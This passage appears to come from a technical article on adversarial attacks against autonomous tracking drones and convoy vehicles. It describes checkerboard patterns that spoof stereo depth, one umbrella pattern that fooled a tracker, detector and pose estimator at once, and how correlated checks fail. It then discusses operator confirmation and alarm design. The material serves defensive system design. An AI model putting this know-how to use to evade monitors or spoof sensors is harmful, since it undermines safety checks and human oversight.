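Lidar and extra cameras can still help indirectly by letting the tracker tell two vehicles apart. Wang and colleagues recommend using them to add depth, because boxes that overlap in a flat image may belong to objects at different distances. When a roadside camera films cars in neighbouring lanes from the side, one car is about a lane's width farther away than the other. Depth helps much less when a drone is close behind two cars driving side by side, because both are at nearly the same distance.

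In a convoy, the follower can also compare its measured distance to the vehicle ahead with the leader's reported position. If the reported position is 40 metres ahead but lidar detects a vehicle at 18 metres, another vehicle has probably cut in.

#### Stripes that give a false distance

Two cameras side by side can measure depth without lidar. A nearby object appears in slightly different places in the two pictures, and the distance follows from the size of that shift:

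d = f × B / x

Here B is the distance between the cameras and x is the shift in pixels. To find x, the software must match each point in one picture with the same point in the other. Repeated patterns make this difficult, because one stripe looks like the next.

In a made-up example, the two cameras are 0.2 metres apart, the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the car ahead is 20 metres away. The car should shift by 10 pixels between the two images. If the stripes on the car repeat every 5 pixels and the software matches each stripe with its neighbour, it calculates a shift of 15 or 5 pixels. The car then appears to be 13.3 or 40 metres away.

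The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack based on this weakness. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's software calculated that part of the patterned surface was closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking. Even a small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

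The team also developed defences and tested them in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled site. For conventional algorithms, they changed the software to recognise repeated patterns and stop the system from choosing a wrong match. They modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, instead of only training them on more examples. The university's announcement does not include success rates, so it is too early to judge how well the defences work. The team will present the study at a security conference in November 2026.

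The Florida attack changes an object's apparent distance, not its identity, and the team did not test target following. The attack could still weaken a check that relies on distance, because a pattern might make the real leader seem to be in the wrong place or a decoy seem to be in the right one. A second camera is a less independent source than radar or lidar because a visible pattern can affect both cameras at once.

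### When one trick defeats two checks

Adding a second check helps only as far as its errors are independent of the first one's. The chance that a decoy passes both is

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

The following figures are invented. Suppose a vision-language model accepts a decoy with a false marking 92% of the time. A second check, which compares radio positions, accepts it 5% of the time whether or not the model was fooled. Both then accept the decoy in 0.92 × 0.05, or 4.6%, of cases. Now suppose the second check is another vision model that reads the same marking, and the marking fools it in 90% of the cases where it fools the first. Both then accept the decoy in 0.92 × 0.90, or about 83%, of cases, which is only slightly lower than the 92% for the first model alone.

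The evasion of VOGUES is an example of dependent checks. The tracker, the detector and the pose estimator are different programs, but all three analyse the same umbrella, so Xie and colleagues could design one pattern that worked against all of them. An attacker would have needed a second method to falsify a radio message or a lidar measurement as well.

Extra checks also make a system reject the true target more often. If two independent checks each accept the true target 95% of the time, both accept it only about 90% of the time. A search drone can take another picture after a false rejection, but a drone in a pursuit may not get a second chance. Its designers therefore have to decide how many lost targets they will accept to prevent one case of following the wrong car.

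### Operator confirmation and disagreement between checks

A human operator can use evidence that the software lacks, such as a radio report that the suspect turned left. But an operator looking at the same misleading picture may make the same mistake as the software. Asking the operator to confirm the target works better if the screen shows the picture from the moment of selection next to the current one, along with the target's distinguishing features and a record of when something blocked it from view. Asking "Is this the right car?" over a live picture of a similar car makes it easy for the operator to say yes without checking.

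The software also needs a rule for when to prompt the operator. VOGUES raised an alarm on 3.7% of ordinary footage. If a drone ran such a check once a second and reported every alarm, the operator would get about two false alarms a minute, or nine with four drones. Most people would soon start to ignore them. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove many of these but delay the warning by a few seconds. In three seconds, the DJI drone that approached an umbrella at 5 metres per second would cover 15 metres, and it started only 12 metres away.

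The system should probably request confirmation after events that often precede a switch, such as the target reappearing from behind a truck, two boxes separating after overlapping, or the camera turning without a command. The Banshee tests showed that a low confidence score is a poor trigger on its own.

While the operator decides, a drone should stop moving closer and keep all the plausible candidates in view. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate would bring back the error that the checks were meant to prevent. Li and colleagues suggest limiting how fast the gimbal can turn, which reduced the success of their attack, or making the drone hover or land. These responses are safe but interrupt the pursuit. A suspect who learned how to set off the alarm could use it to escape, so hovering should be a short pause that lets the operator reselect the target, rather than automatically ending the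 mission.

A convoy follower should treat avoiding collisions and identifying its leader as separate problems. If any reliable sensor detects an obstacle close ahead, the follower should slow down, even if it can't identify the obstacle. If the sensors agree on the distance but the vehicle ahead may not be the leader, braking hard won't settle which vehicle it is, and Rampazzi warns in the University of Florida announcement that an unexpected hard brake can endanger the vehicles behind. The follower should instead widen the gap and ask the leader's crew for confirmation, staying on its planned route even if the vehicle ahead takes a different exit. If the crew doesn't answer, the follower should stop at the next safe place.
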